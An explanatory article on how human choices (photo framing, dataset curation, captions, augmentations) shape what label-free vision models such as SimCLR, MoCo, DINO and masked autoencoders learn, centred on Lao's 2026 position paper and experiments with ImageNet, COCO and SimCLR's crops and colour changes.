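# Human choices in label-free vision models: curated photographs, captions and augmentations

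## What it means to learn from images without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on a task built from the data itself, without category labels from people. In computer vision the data are images, often millions of them, and the trained network turns any picture into a compact numerical description. Engineers then reuse that description for other work, such as naming the object in a photograph or tracing its outline. In their 2021 review, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues judged that these methods were approaching, and sometimes surpassing, the performance of networks trained on labelled images.

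The descriptions also group pictures in familiar ways. Photographs of dogs get similar descriptions, and so do photographs of cups, although training never involved either word. Part of the reason may be that the world contains dogs and cups. But people also shaped the training. They took the photographs, selected them for the collection and may have captioned them, and an engineer decided which alterations to an image should leave its description unchanged. How much of the familiar grouping comes from those decisions is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "without labels" covers.

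### From pixels to features

A vision network turns an image's pixel values, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called the image's representation. The numbers in the list are its features. A small vision transformer produces 384 of them, and the older, widely used ResNet-50 produces 2,048. Ericsson and colleagues write the system as two functions, $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The extractor $h$ turns the image $x$ into its representation, and a much smaller "head" $g$ turns the representation into an answer, such as "Labrador". In supervised learning, people label every training image with the right answer, and training adjusts $h$ and $g$ together until the system's answers match the labels. The extractor needs so many labelled examples because it can have hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters.

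Self-supervised training replaces human labels with answers that a program can derive from the image. For example, the program might hide part of an image and use the hidden part as the right answer. Researchers call predicting such answers a pretext task, because solving it is not the end goal. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the extractor. They attach a new head for the task they care about, then either train only that head on a modest labelled set or train the extractor too, which is called fine-tuning.

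The word "unsupervised" has a narrow meaning in this setting. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the MoCo method, uses it to mean "not supervised by *human*-annotated labels". Under that definition, people can still choose the training images and design the training task.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning starts from two altered copies of one photograph, say two different crops with the colours shifted. The network has to match the copies to each other among a crowd of other photographs. The usual measure of failure, or loss, is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. With MoCo's symbols for the vectors, and a score $s$ for each key, it comes to

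$$\text{loss}(q) = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}, \qquad s_+ = \frac{q \cdot k_+}{\tau}, \quad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\tau}$$

Here $q$, the query, is the feature vector of one altered copy, and $k_+$, the positive key, is the vector of the other copy. The keys $k_1$ to $k_K$ are the $K$ negatives, which come from other images. Each score $s$ is the similarity between the query and one key, measured by the dot product $q \cdot k$ and divided by a temperature $\tau$. Since MoCo scales every vector to length one, the dot product is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature is a small positive number, 0.07 in MoCo. Dividing by it stretches the differences between similarities, so the negatives closest to the query dominate the sum. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the correct key, and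 the loss is its negative logarithm, which is low when the probability is high.

Suppose the two copies have a similarity of 0.8 and each of 1,000 negatives has a similarity of 0.1 to the query. The fraction is then about 0.96 and the loss about 0.04. If the negatives' similarity rises to 0.5, the fraction drops to about 0.07 and the loss rises to 2.7, even though the two copies are still just as similar. So training has to pull copies of one image together and push different images apart.

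The formula doesn't refer to categories. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines the negatives as independent random draws from the data, so a photograph of a second Labrador counts as a negative for the first, just as a photograph of a bridge does. If the network still places the two Labradors close together, this is presumably because it has to describe each image by what survives cropping and recolouring, and two Labradors share much of that.

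*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that the best possible scoring function for its contrastive loss estimates the ratio of how probable an item is given its partner to how probable it is as a random draw. Human decisions affect both parts of this ratio. The top depends on how engineers make the pairs, and the bottom depends on which images are in the collection. Changing the pairing method or the collection therefore changes what an ideal network would learn.

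*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple contrastive method called SimCLR. It makes two altered versions of every image in a batch and uses all the other altered images as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each pair 16,382 negatives. MoCo avoids such large batches by keeping a queue of keys from recent batches.

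### Self-distillation and masked reconstruction

DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), uses no negatives. It has two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. The program takes two large crops and several small ones from each image; the student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed number of slots with no assigned meaning, and training adjusts the student until its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for another. The teacher's parameters are a slow moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1, and are not trained directly. Without negatives, a network could satisfy the training objective by giving every image the same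 output. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's output: subtracting a running average stops any one slot from dominating, and a low temperature keeps the distribution from going flat. People were surprised to find that the trained network's attention maps followed the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and its successor, gives the overlap between those maps and the true outlines as 45.9, against 27.3 for the same kind of network with supervised training.

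*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses masked reconstruction. It divides an image into square patches and removes 75 per cent of them at random. An encoder processes the remaining quarter, and a small decoder predicts the pixel values of the missing patches. The loss is the average squared error over the missing patches alone. Removing so many patches matters because images are repetitive. If only a few were missing, the network could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures, without representing the object at all. The network does not have to match altered copies of an image, so the engineer's choice of alterations matters less than in SimCLR or DINO.

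### Scoring the features

To find out whether a representation is any good, researchers mostly use two tests. In a linear probe they freeze the extractor and train a single linear classifier on its features:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\phi(h(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The $x_i$ are $N$ labelled images, the $y_i$ are their labels, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for wrong answers. Training changes only $\phi$, the classifier's parameters. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries through the space of features, so a high score on new images means that the features already mostly separated the categories. Chen and colleagues call this accuracy a "proxy for representation quality".

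The k-NN test needs no training. It stores the features of the labelled images, finds the *k* stored images nearest to a new one, and predicts its category by a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most runs. They adopted the test partly because probe results varied a good deal with settings such as the learning rate. The two tests can give different results. In their comparison, a SimCLR ResNet-50 scored 69.1 per cent on ImageNet with a linear probe and only 60.7 with k-NN, while a small DINO transformer scored 77.0 and 74.5. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, a linear classifier can learn to ignore features unrelated to the labels.

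Neither test measures everything that is useful in a network. He and colleagues trained the masked autoencoder both without augmentation and with random crops. The two versions scored 65.7 and 73.5 per cent on the probe, but 84.0 and 84.9 per cent after fine-tuning, so cropping had mostly made the categories easier to identify with the probe.

Both tests also depend on the labels $y_i$, which people wrote. A network that sorted photographs well by lighting, or by the distance from camera to subject, would do badly on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but its low score would not measure how orderly its own scheme was. Chen and colleagues also used ImageNet probe accuracy to compare augmentations, so the labels influenced the training recipe even though they were not used to update the network's weights.

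### Four routes for human judgement

The earliest human choice is framing. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, the right way up and reasonably large. Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, ran Google image searches for "tiger" and "cup". The tigers mostly appeared centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right. A search engine had already ranked these pictures, so they are not a clean sample of what photographers do. Framing especially affects contrastive training, which treats two random crops of an image as the same thing. Two crops of a centred dog probably both contain part of the dog, but two crops of a busy street might contain a bicycle and a shop window.

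People select the photographs in a training set, and removing the labels does not undo that selection. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. In the MoCo paper, He and colleagues describe its classes as well balanced and its images as generally iconic views of objects. They also trained on 940 million Instagram pictures, which they call "relatively uncurated", but those pictures came from around 1,500 hashtags related to the ImageNet categories. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) write more bluntly that self-supervised learning on ImageNet "is not completely 'self-supervised'", and point out that the collection has far more tench and Bedlington terriers than ordinary photography does, and fewer faces and landscapes.

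Captions can influence what a network learns in two ways. Engineers can train the network to match each image with its text, as in CLIP. Or curators can use the text to decide which images to keep and then discard it. The network then trains on pixels alone, but the text still influenced which images it sees. The Instagram hashtags are an example of the second use.

The last route is the choice of invariances, the changes to an image that should leave the output nearly the same. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring a road sign, Lao's example, can reverse its meaning. Ericsson and colleagues write that designing pretext tasks in general "requires and exploits human prior knowledge" about the structure of the data.

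### Lao's position paper

Lao's paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes the case most directly. He argues that when an object sits in the centre of a training image, a photographer meant to put it there and a dataset's creator meant to include the picture, and that those intentions supervise the network even without labels. He accepts the standard definition of unsupervised learning and does not object to training on large collections, but he objects that "unsupervised" now covers methods with very different assumptions. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a textbook-style review, shows how loosely such terms can be used. It describes DINO's attention maps as arising despite training "with no supervision", although the training images came from ImageNet, a curated dataset.

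Lao thinks the problem has grown because of how researchers now use these networks. A model trained on handwritten digits used to be applied to handwritten digits, so its assumptions were easy to see. Today researchers use a handful of pre-trained networks for all kinds of tasks. Lao checked all 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that a rising share relied on an outside pre-trained model, very often DINO, CLIP or MoCo. If such a paper reports that its method discovers objects by itself, that ability may come from the pre-trained network and the images used to train it. Lao calls these counts descriptive. They record researchers' habits and are not evidence about what networks learn.

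His evidence is a chart of DINO-family models, whose ImageNet probe accuracy rises with more object-centric training images and falls when the extra images are more generic. He attributes the fall to training that still forces crops to match when they no longer show the same object. That is plausible, but ImageNet's categories are object-centric, so the fall could also mean that the network's features had shifted towards things that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

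His remedy is disclosure, in the form of a six-row checklist for papers that claim to learn without labels:

| Item | What authors would state |
|---|---|
| Pre-training dependence | Whether the method builds on a pre-trained network, which one, and roughly how much computing it took |
| Frozen or adaptive reliance | Whether that network stays fixed or gets further training, and in which layers |
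| Pre-training data scope | Size and type of the data, public or private, and overlap with the final task |
| Data distribution priors | Sources, filtering rules, and any leaning towards centred objects, certain viewpoints or certain scenes |
| Learning invariances | The augmentations, what they teach the network to ignore, and where that fails |
| Evaluation leakage | Whether anyone tuned the pre-training on the evaluation data |

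The table has one row for both framing and selection, and no separate row for captions. If captions were used only to pick images, readers would find out only if authors listed this as a filtering rule.

Lao considers the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is largely a matter of words. Somebody designs the sensor, collects the data and picks the objective, and a system with no assumptions could not learn anything. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable and adds that they are desirable. He replies that this makes it more important to state them, since unstated assumptions make it hard to tell why a method works or when it will fail. This reply justifies the checklist, but it does not show that a photographer's habit of centring things should be called "supervision", and someone could fill in all six rows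 while rejecting the word.

Lao also concedes that some useful priors come from geometry, motion, physical interaction or the order of events in time. A network can learn depth from the constraint that its measurements of a scene must agree with one another, and it can pick out objects because they move independently of their surroundings. Lao holds that these cases only clarify his argument, since he wants authors to name the source of a prior, whether or not it is human. But they also mean that some grouping comes from the world itself, and that a network might arrive at something like "object" with little help from photographers.

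### Three claims and two comparisons

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims. The first is that people influenced the data. This is true of practically every collection, including satellite images, because somebody chose the orbit and the camera. A stronger claim is that the influence carries category information, so that the human choices alone would reveal something about which pictures belong together. ImageNet's makers revealed a lot by gathering roughly equal numbers of pictures for each of 1,000 categories, whereas moderators who remove harmful posts reveal little about cups and bowls. The strongest claim is that without the influence, the network would have learned different categories, or the same ones less well. This does not follow from the other two. A "dog" hashtag carries category information, but dogs may look distinctive enough for a network to group them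 equally well from untagged photographs.

Lao's examples establish the influence of human choices and make a good case that this influence carries category information. He offers little evidence on the counterfactual beyond the DINO chart. Testing it requires an experiment, and there are two basic designs.

Researchers can test the effects of framing and selection by keeping the training method and changing the images. Tian and colleagues took BYOL, a self-supervised method that, like DINO, needs no negatives, and trained it on some 95 million Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet. ImageNet probe accuracy fell from 74.3 to 65.3 per cent. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one DINOv3 network from scratch, each on 10 million images of a different kind: everyday photographs,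 satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. They measured how well each network's features predicted human brain activity in response to ordinary photographs. All three networks improved with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs predicted brain activity clearly better than the others, in both early visual areas and the prefrontal cortex.

Results from this design are hard to interpret because image sets differ in many ways at once. Satellite pictures lack a photographer's framing, but they also lack faces, furniture and a horizon, so the brain result shows that the kind of image matters but cannot isolate the photographer's effect. It is also hard to hold the method constant. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes training one method on several image sets, partly to learn whether ImageNet's close, centred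 views are critical. Changing the images required changes to the augmentations, so the researchers had to train a new ImageNet baseline to match. A drop in probe accuracy is ambiguous too, because it shows that the network separates ImageNet's categories less well but not whether it has formed others. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* offers a hint that the training images may affect which categories form. Its ImageNet-trained model developed units selective for faces, scenes and words but very few for bodies, which the paper tentatively attributes to a lack of varied poses in ImageNet, though nobody had yet changed the images to check.

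The other design keeps the images and changes the training signal, for instance by adding captions or dropping an invariance. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) includes several such comparisons in a study of 162 networks. One compares models trained on the same 15 million captioned Flickr images, some with SimCLR, some with CLIP and some with both. Another compares 25 networks that share an architecture and a set of images but were each trained on a different task. The study measured universality, which is how consistently a dimension of one network's similarity structure appears in the others. More universal dimensions tended to be better at grouping pictures by the object categories people use, with a correlation of 0.63. Among the 25 networks, universality clearly varied with the task and was highest for object classification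 and lowest for removing image noise. But all 25 scored low, and across the full set of models, neither architecture, objective nor training data explained universality by itself.

Human choices about data may matter more than that last finding might suggest. The study could not have settled the question, because its models learned from collections such as ImageNet, LAION and the Flickr images, which all consist largely of pictures that people took and posted. A habit common to all those photographers would not appear as a difference between the networks.

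## ImageNet with its labels removed

Researchers developed most of the early contrastive methods on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, without using its category labels. How people had built the dataset determines which human choices removing the labels eliminated and which remained.

### How people made the collection

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2006. She took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets from general to specific. WordNet has more than 100,000 sets, and Li's team kept 21,841 of them, all countable nouns that a picture can illustrate. This rule excluded words such as "justice".

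The team then collected candidate pictures for each noun from Flickr and from search engines such as Yahoo and MSN, using synonyms in several languages. For the German shepherd, the queries included "Alsatian" and "pastore tedesco". The searches returned more than 160 million candidates. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked whether each picture matched its noun. About 14.2 million pictures passed, fewer than one in eleven.

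The 1,000-class version is a trimmed set for an annual competition that began in 2010. Its classes do not overlap, and each is as specific as the hierarchy gets, so it has "German shepherd" but no "mammal". The classes are close to equal in size, with an average of about 1,281 training pictures each, while in the full collection some categories have ten pictures or fewer and others have thousands. The mix of subjects also depends on how people drew the categories. Ninety of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about 9 per cent of the photographs are of dogs.

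A network trained without the label file isn't given the class of each picture. With 1,000 classes of equal size, that leaves out about 10 bits of information per picture ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$). The pictures still reflect the choice of nouns, the search engines' rankings, the workers' rejections and the class sizes. For example, the unlabelled collection probably still includes more than a thousand photographs of Bedlington terriers, although nothing identifies them as such. Later researchers also used ImageNet's pictures as examples for finding similar ones elsewhere.

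The workers had to judge only whether an object was present, not whether it was alone or in the middle, so the centred compositions probably came from the photographers and search engines more than from the workers. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 1.7 objects per picture for ImageNet, compared with 7.3 for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 8.4 for OpenImages, another collection of crowded photographs.

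### Why cropping suits these pictures

A small calculation shows how much a centred subject helps when a contrastive network has to match two crops. Suppose that a picture has one main object and that each crop contains it with probability 0.9. If the crops are independent, both contain it with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Now suppose that a picture has ten objects and each crop lands on exactly one of them, all equally likely. The chance that both crops land on the same object is

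$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^2 = 0.1$$

For the centred picture, four pairs in five train the network to group two views of a dog together. Nine in ten pairs from the crowded picture train it to group different objects, such as a chair with a window or a kettle with a table.

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that contrastive methods owed much of their success to this property of ImageNet. They first measured how consistently a network's most responsive units kept responding as an object's appearance changed. When something hid part of the object, a network trained with MoCo v2, an updated MoCo, scored 84.2 per cent of the maximum, against 80.9 for a network trained with labels. When the viewpoint changed, MoCo v2 scored 85.2 and the network trained with labels scored 89.5. These results fit MoCo v2's training, since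 cropping hides part of an object, much as an obstacle does, but doesn't show the object from another viewpoint. Cropping can teach a network to cope with hidden parts only if both crops show the same object.

To test the dependence on centred objects, they trained MoCo v2 on three sets of similar size: 118,000 whole COCO photographs, 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO, and a random tenth of ImageNet. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. One test used whole photographs from Pascal VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object types, and another used single objects cut out of Pascal VOC. The Pascal scores below are mean average precision and the ImageNet scores are accuracy, all in per cent.

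| Training images | Whole Pascal photographs | Objects cut from Pascal | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole COCO photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| Objects cut from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on isolated objects raised the network's score on isolated objects by 3.4 points but lowered its score on whole photographs by 4.8. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that training on whole scenes works well for whole photographs because the network can use backgrounds and objects that tend to appear together, though they also note that the cut-outs contain far fewer pixels and less variety. They also tested whether a network trained on scenes does badly on cut-outs only because they look unfamiliar. On whole photographs containing either a table or a chair but not both, the network trained on cut-outs still scored higher, 74.9 to 73.6.

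This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the effect is modest. On ImageNet, cutting out the objects gained 0.6 points. Training MoCo v2 on all of ImageNet instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 38.5 to 67.5, so at this scale the number of pictures mattered far more than isolating the objects. The cut-outs also relied on human help, because COCO's annotators had drawn the boxes.

### Scenes that work nearly as well

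Van Gansbeke and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion a year later. They too trained MoCo v2, using 118,000 pictures each from ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages in separate runs, and ran linear probes on seven other collections. The COCO-trained network scored 5.7 points lower than the ImageNet-trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small single-object pictures, and 6.3 points lower on photographs of pets. It scored 2.3 and 3.6 points higher on two collections of scenes, Places and SUN, and 5.1 points higher on whole Pascal photographs. On all the harder tasks they tried, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, COCO training matched or slightly beat ImageNet training.

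Van Gansbeke and colleagues present this as a correction. They write that contrastive methods "do not suffer from pretraining on scene-centric datasets", and object that the earlier experiment tested only isolated objects with linear classifiers. The objection isn't quite fair, because Purushwalkam and Gupta also tested whole Pascal photographs, and COCO training beat the tenth of ImageNet on those too. The two sets of results agree rather well, and the papers differ mainly over which test should count. In both sets, training on ImageNet works better for recognising single objects, while training on COCO works better for pictures with a lot in them.

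They also differ on how often two crops fail to overlap. Each crop from the standard program covers between 20 and 100 per cent of the picture's area. Two crops must overlap if their areas add up to more than the whole picture, which happens in about 72 per cent of pairs if the program draws each area evenly from that range. Many of the remaining pairs overlap by chance. Van Gansbeke and colleagues measured the overlap and found that pairs with none were rare. In the ten-object calculation each crop holds a single object, whereas a real crop of a kitchen might hold six of the ten, several of which also appear in the other crop.

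They then limited how much the crops could overlap during training on COCO. This made the task harder, as the higher training loss showed, but the features did about as well on other tasks as before. Their explanation is that two patches of one photograph share the camera, the light and the place even when they share no object. If so, a network that has to match a kettle with a kitchen window can still learn something about kitchens. This would help with Places but do little for telling kettles from toasters, which roughly matches the scores.

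Smaller crops helped when the researchers added several covering 5 to 14 per cent of the picture and matched each with a large crop. The accuracy on ImageNet of a model trained on COCO rose from 49.3 to 53.4 per cent, and to 54.0 when the small crops had to fall inside the large one. A small crop of a kettle and a large crop that includes the kettle have an object in common, so the size of the crops matters less than which ones the program pairs.

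The ties on harder tasks come mostly from tests that allow further training with labels, which can make up for a weak starting point. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling every pixel in street scenes, MoCo v2 scored 70.1 whether it was pre-trained on ImageNet or on 90,000 driving pictures. A network with no pre-training scored 65.0. Because pre-training added only about five points, the tie is weak evidence about how the two networks had learned to represent images. The linear probes are more informative on that point, and they show a clear difference.

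Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) replaced ImageNet more thoroughly with *PASS*, a collection of about 1.4 million Flickr photographs that contain no people and have no category labels. Networks trained on it with MoCo v2 and DINO transferred to other tasks about as well as networks trained on ImageNet, even for estimating human poses. This counts against the idea that useful features depend on ImageNet's list of nouns or its similarly sized classes. It does not test the effect of framing, since Flickr's users still chose where to point the camera. The result is also compatible with the nine-point fall that Tian and colleagues saw when they trained BYOL on Flickr photographs, because they measured accuracy on ImageNet's own categories.

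### Methods that depend less on whole crops

In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) compared methods that match whole views of a picture with methods that predict its hidden patches, including one of their own called SplitMask. The patch-predicting methods were less sensitive to the type and number of training pictures. Crowded scenes cause fewer problems for these methods because they don't have to match crops. When trained on COCO's pictures alone, the researchers' approach detected and outlined COCO's objects better than a comparable network that had started from labelled ImageNet training. The comparison favours COCO, though, because the network trained on the same kind of picture that it was later tested on.

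*A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison. The researchers trained five existing methods on 241,000 pictures from each of four sources: ImageNet, COCO, pictures crawled from the web, and video frames from wearable cameras. The methods were DINO, the masked autoencoder, SplitMask, BEiT (which also predicts hidden patches) and iBOT, which adds patch prediction to DINO. Each network supplied the vision for a robot controller that learned 13 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a cabinet, from 25 demonstrations per task. The researchers also tested how well the networks outlined objects.

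DINO and iBOT did best on most tasks, usually after training on ImageNet, and got substantially worse at manipulation after training on COCO. The masked autoencoder also got worse, which counts against the view that the choice of training images doesn't matter for methods based on patch prediction. The researchers also measured how closely each network's attention followed the outlines of objects in Pascal VOC, and found a correlation of 0.72 between that score and success at the robot tasks. They conclude that DINO and iBOT fail when trained on scenes because they no longer learn to pick out objects. The correlation is consistent with this explanation, but it covers a small set of networks, and COCO differs from ImageNet in subject matter as well as composition.

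When Wen and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 241,000 to more than a million, DINO and iBOT became worse at manipulation with both centred pictures and scenes, while the masked autoencoder improved. They suspect that matching views of more pictures discards the fine spatial detail a robot needs to grasp a handle. A network can therefore get better at naming objects while getting worse at handling them, and researchers who test only one of these skills will miss the other trend.

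### Finding the objects automatically

If centred objects help, a program might supply them without a photographer. In the 2020 paper, Purushwalkam and Gupta tried this with video. Their program, which used no labels, proposed regions in each frame, followed them through time by matching features, and treated two appearances of the same region as a pair. Ordinary MoCo v2 training on video frames gave a score of 70.9 on objects cut from Pascal and an ImageNet accuracy of 30.3. Their method raised these to 75.9 and 36.5. Using tracks annotated by people instead gave only slightly higher results, 76.2 and 37.5.

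Zhu, He and Wu (2023), in *Coarse Is Better?*, did something similar with still photographs. They train a network on whole scenes in the usual way, then add up its features at each location to get a rough map of where objects might be. They score a large number of ready-made boxes against the map and keep the five best that don't overlap too much. Finally, they crop each box into a separate picture and train a new network from scratch on those pictures.

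They compared this with other ways of cropping the 5,011 training photographs of Pascal VOC 2007. With BYOL, whole photographs gave a detection score of 63.3, and exact human-drawn boxes gave 66.9. Cutting each photograph into a fixed grid of five pieces scored higher than the human boxes, at 68.1, and the automatic boxes scored 69.5. Zhu and colleagues raised the score of the human boxes to 69.7 by adding a margin around them, which reduced the share of object pixels in the average crop from 100 to 48 per cent. Crops with only 20 per cent object pixels scored lowest, at 60.4. Including some of the surroundings seems to help, as long as the crop contains an object.

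Part of the gain may come from extra training updates. Each photograph yields five crops, so with the same number of passes through the data, the models trained on crops were probably updated more often. That can't be the full explanation, because the crops with few object pixels did worse than whole photographs. But 5,011 pictures is a very small training set, and the ranking might change with a larger one.

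Wen and colleagues developed SlotMIM, a method that learns to find objects during training. It sorts the patches of a picture into a few hundred learned groups, pools the patches of each group, and contrasts the pooled regions instead of whole crops. They trained several versions on the same COCO pictures and ran a k-NN test on ImageNet's categories. A version that only predicted hidden patches within one view scored 27.7 per cent, while the full method, which also matches patches and regions across views, scored 46.2. Both versions had seen the same centred objects, so a low score after training on scenes may reflect the method as much as the photographs. A photographer's framing seems to help contrastive learning, but it also seems at least partly replaceable.

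### Equal classes and the shape of the loss

The near-equal class sizes are a separate matter from framing, and their effect is less obvious. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, trace it to the part of the loss that stops a network from giving every picture the same output. The clearest case is a method called Masked Siamese Networks (MSN). It gives each picture a set of probabilities over $K$ learned groups, and its loss for a batch of $N$ pictures is

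$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^+, p_n) \;-\; \lambda H(\bar p)$$

Here $p_n$ and $p_n^+$ are the group probabilities for two views of picture $n$. The first term is small when both views are confidently assigned to the same group, but on its own it would allow the network to put every picture into one group. The second term prevents this by rewarding high entropy $H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the probabilities over the batch and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Entropy is highest when all the groups are equally full, so the loss is lowest when the network finds features that divide the batch evenly.

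If a network with two groups divides a batch of 90 dogs and 10 cups into dogs and cups, $\bar p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and the entropy is 0.33. If half the pictures happen to have a dark background, dividing them by background gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and an entropy of 0.69. When both divisions are equally stable from one crop to the next, dividing by background gives the lower loss. With 50 dogs and 50 cups, the two divisions would have the same loss. Real networks have many more groups and could split the dogs further, perhaps by breed, but also by pose or lighting.

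Other methods have the same tendency through different mechanisms. SwAV, which also assigns pictures to groups, requires every group to receive an equal share of the batch. VICReg has no groups, but it requires features to vary across the batch and to be uncorrelated with one another. Assran and colleagues prove that with the usual settings this amounts to a form of k-means, a clustering procedure that works best when clusters are about the same size. Under further assumptions the proof extends to SimCLR, where the effect comes from the negatives. In a batch that is mostly dogs, a dog's negatives are mostly other dogs, so the network has to find features that distinguish them.

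The experiment used ImageNet and varied only the composition of the batches. In one condition, each batch drew evenly from 960 classes. In the other, each batch drew from only 8 classes for SimCLR, or 2 for MSN and VICReg. Every picture had the same overall chance of selection in both conditions, so the networks learned from the same collection. The sampling program needed the labels to compose the batches, but the loss did not use them.

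Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. Scores for estimating distance in images hardly changed. When the researchers generated pictures to show what MSN's groups had captured, the groups from mixed batches tended to match ImageNet classes, and those from the narrow batches tended to match shape, pose or texture. The masked autoencoder, which makes no comparisons across a batch, lost 0.1 points of ImageNet accuracy. data2vec, which trains a network to match another network's features without any term for spreading them out, lost 0.8.

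In a second experiment, Assran and colleagues changed the loss instead, modifying MSN so that the target for $\bar p$ could be a few large groups and many small ones. They trained it on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in which common species have many more pictures than rare ones. Accuracy at naming the species rose from 29.1 to 30.1 per cent with a generic uneven target, and to 32.1 per cent when the target followed the true species counts. When they trained on ImageNet, the generic uneven target lowered accuracy on the same species test from 41.9 to 22.0 per cent.

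Of the results on ImageNet's construction, this one comes closest to showing that a human decision changed what a network learned. The organisers of a competition made the classes roughly equal in size, and several later methods have losses that suit such classes. This fits Lao's description of supervision in such cases as "displaced into the interaction between the dataset and the objective".

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary unbalanced collections. Van Gansbeke and colleagues compared a balanced subset of ImageNet with an unbalanced one of the same size, 118,000 pictures, in which a few classes were large and most were small. MoCo v2 did as well when trained on the unbalanced subset as on the balanced one in nearly every test, scoring 69.1 against 68.9 per cent on pets and 45.3 against 45.0 on Places. A batch from an unbalanced collection still contains many classes,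 and few real collections would produce batches with only two. MoCo's queue of negatives probably also protects it from an unusual batch. However, the tests used other collections' categories, so the scores would not have shown whether the network had learned ImageNet's rarest classes badly.

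## SimCLR's crops and colour changes

Training a contrastive network to match altered copies of a photograph pushes it to ignore whatever the alterations change. Many later methods adopted the alterations that SimCLR used in 2020. *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020) traces the ideas behind these alterations to AMDIM, a slightly older contrastive method. SimCLR's program applies up to five changes to each copy.

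| Change | How often and how strongly | What the network can learn to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, then resize | Always; the crop covers 8 to 100 per cent of the picture | Where the subject is, how large it looks and which part of it is visible |
| Mirror image | Half the time | Left and right |
| Colour jitter | 80 per cent of the time; shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | The colour of the light, and also of the object |
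| Greyscale | 20 per cent of the time | Colour altogether |
| Blur | Half the time | Fine texture and sharpness of focus |

These choices suit most household objects, though greyscale hides whether a tomato is ripe. The colour changes are also more drastic than they may look in the table. Jitter and greyscale operate independently, so a copy keeps its original colours with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Both copies keep theirs with probability $0.16^2 \approx 0.026$, so exact colour is an unreliable clue in about 39 pairs out of 40.

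### Why cropping needed colour changes

Chen and colleagues chose this set partly by testing seven alterations singly and in pairs. For each test, they trained a network on ImageNet and evaluated it with a linear probe. They altered only one of the two copies, which lowered the scores overall but isolated the effect of each alteration.

Cropping alone gave an accuracy of 33.1 per cent and colour distortion alone gave 18.8. Together they gave 56.3, the best result of any pair. The second-best addition to cropping was a filter that keeps only the edges in a picture, at 46.0. Adding blur to cropping raised accuracy only a little, to 35.0, and adding rotation lowered it slightly, to 30.2.

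*Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* (Chen and Hinton, 2020) explains the jump. Two crops of one photograph usually have much the same mix of colours, because they share the light and often the background. A network can therefore match them by comparing colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour, without representing any shapes. Changing the colours of each crop separately removes that shortcut. The edge filter's good result fits this explanation, since the filter also removes most of the colour information.

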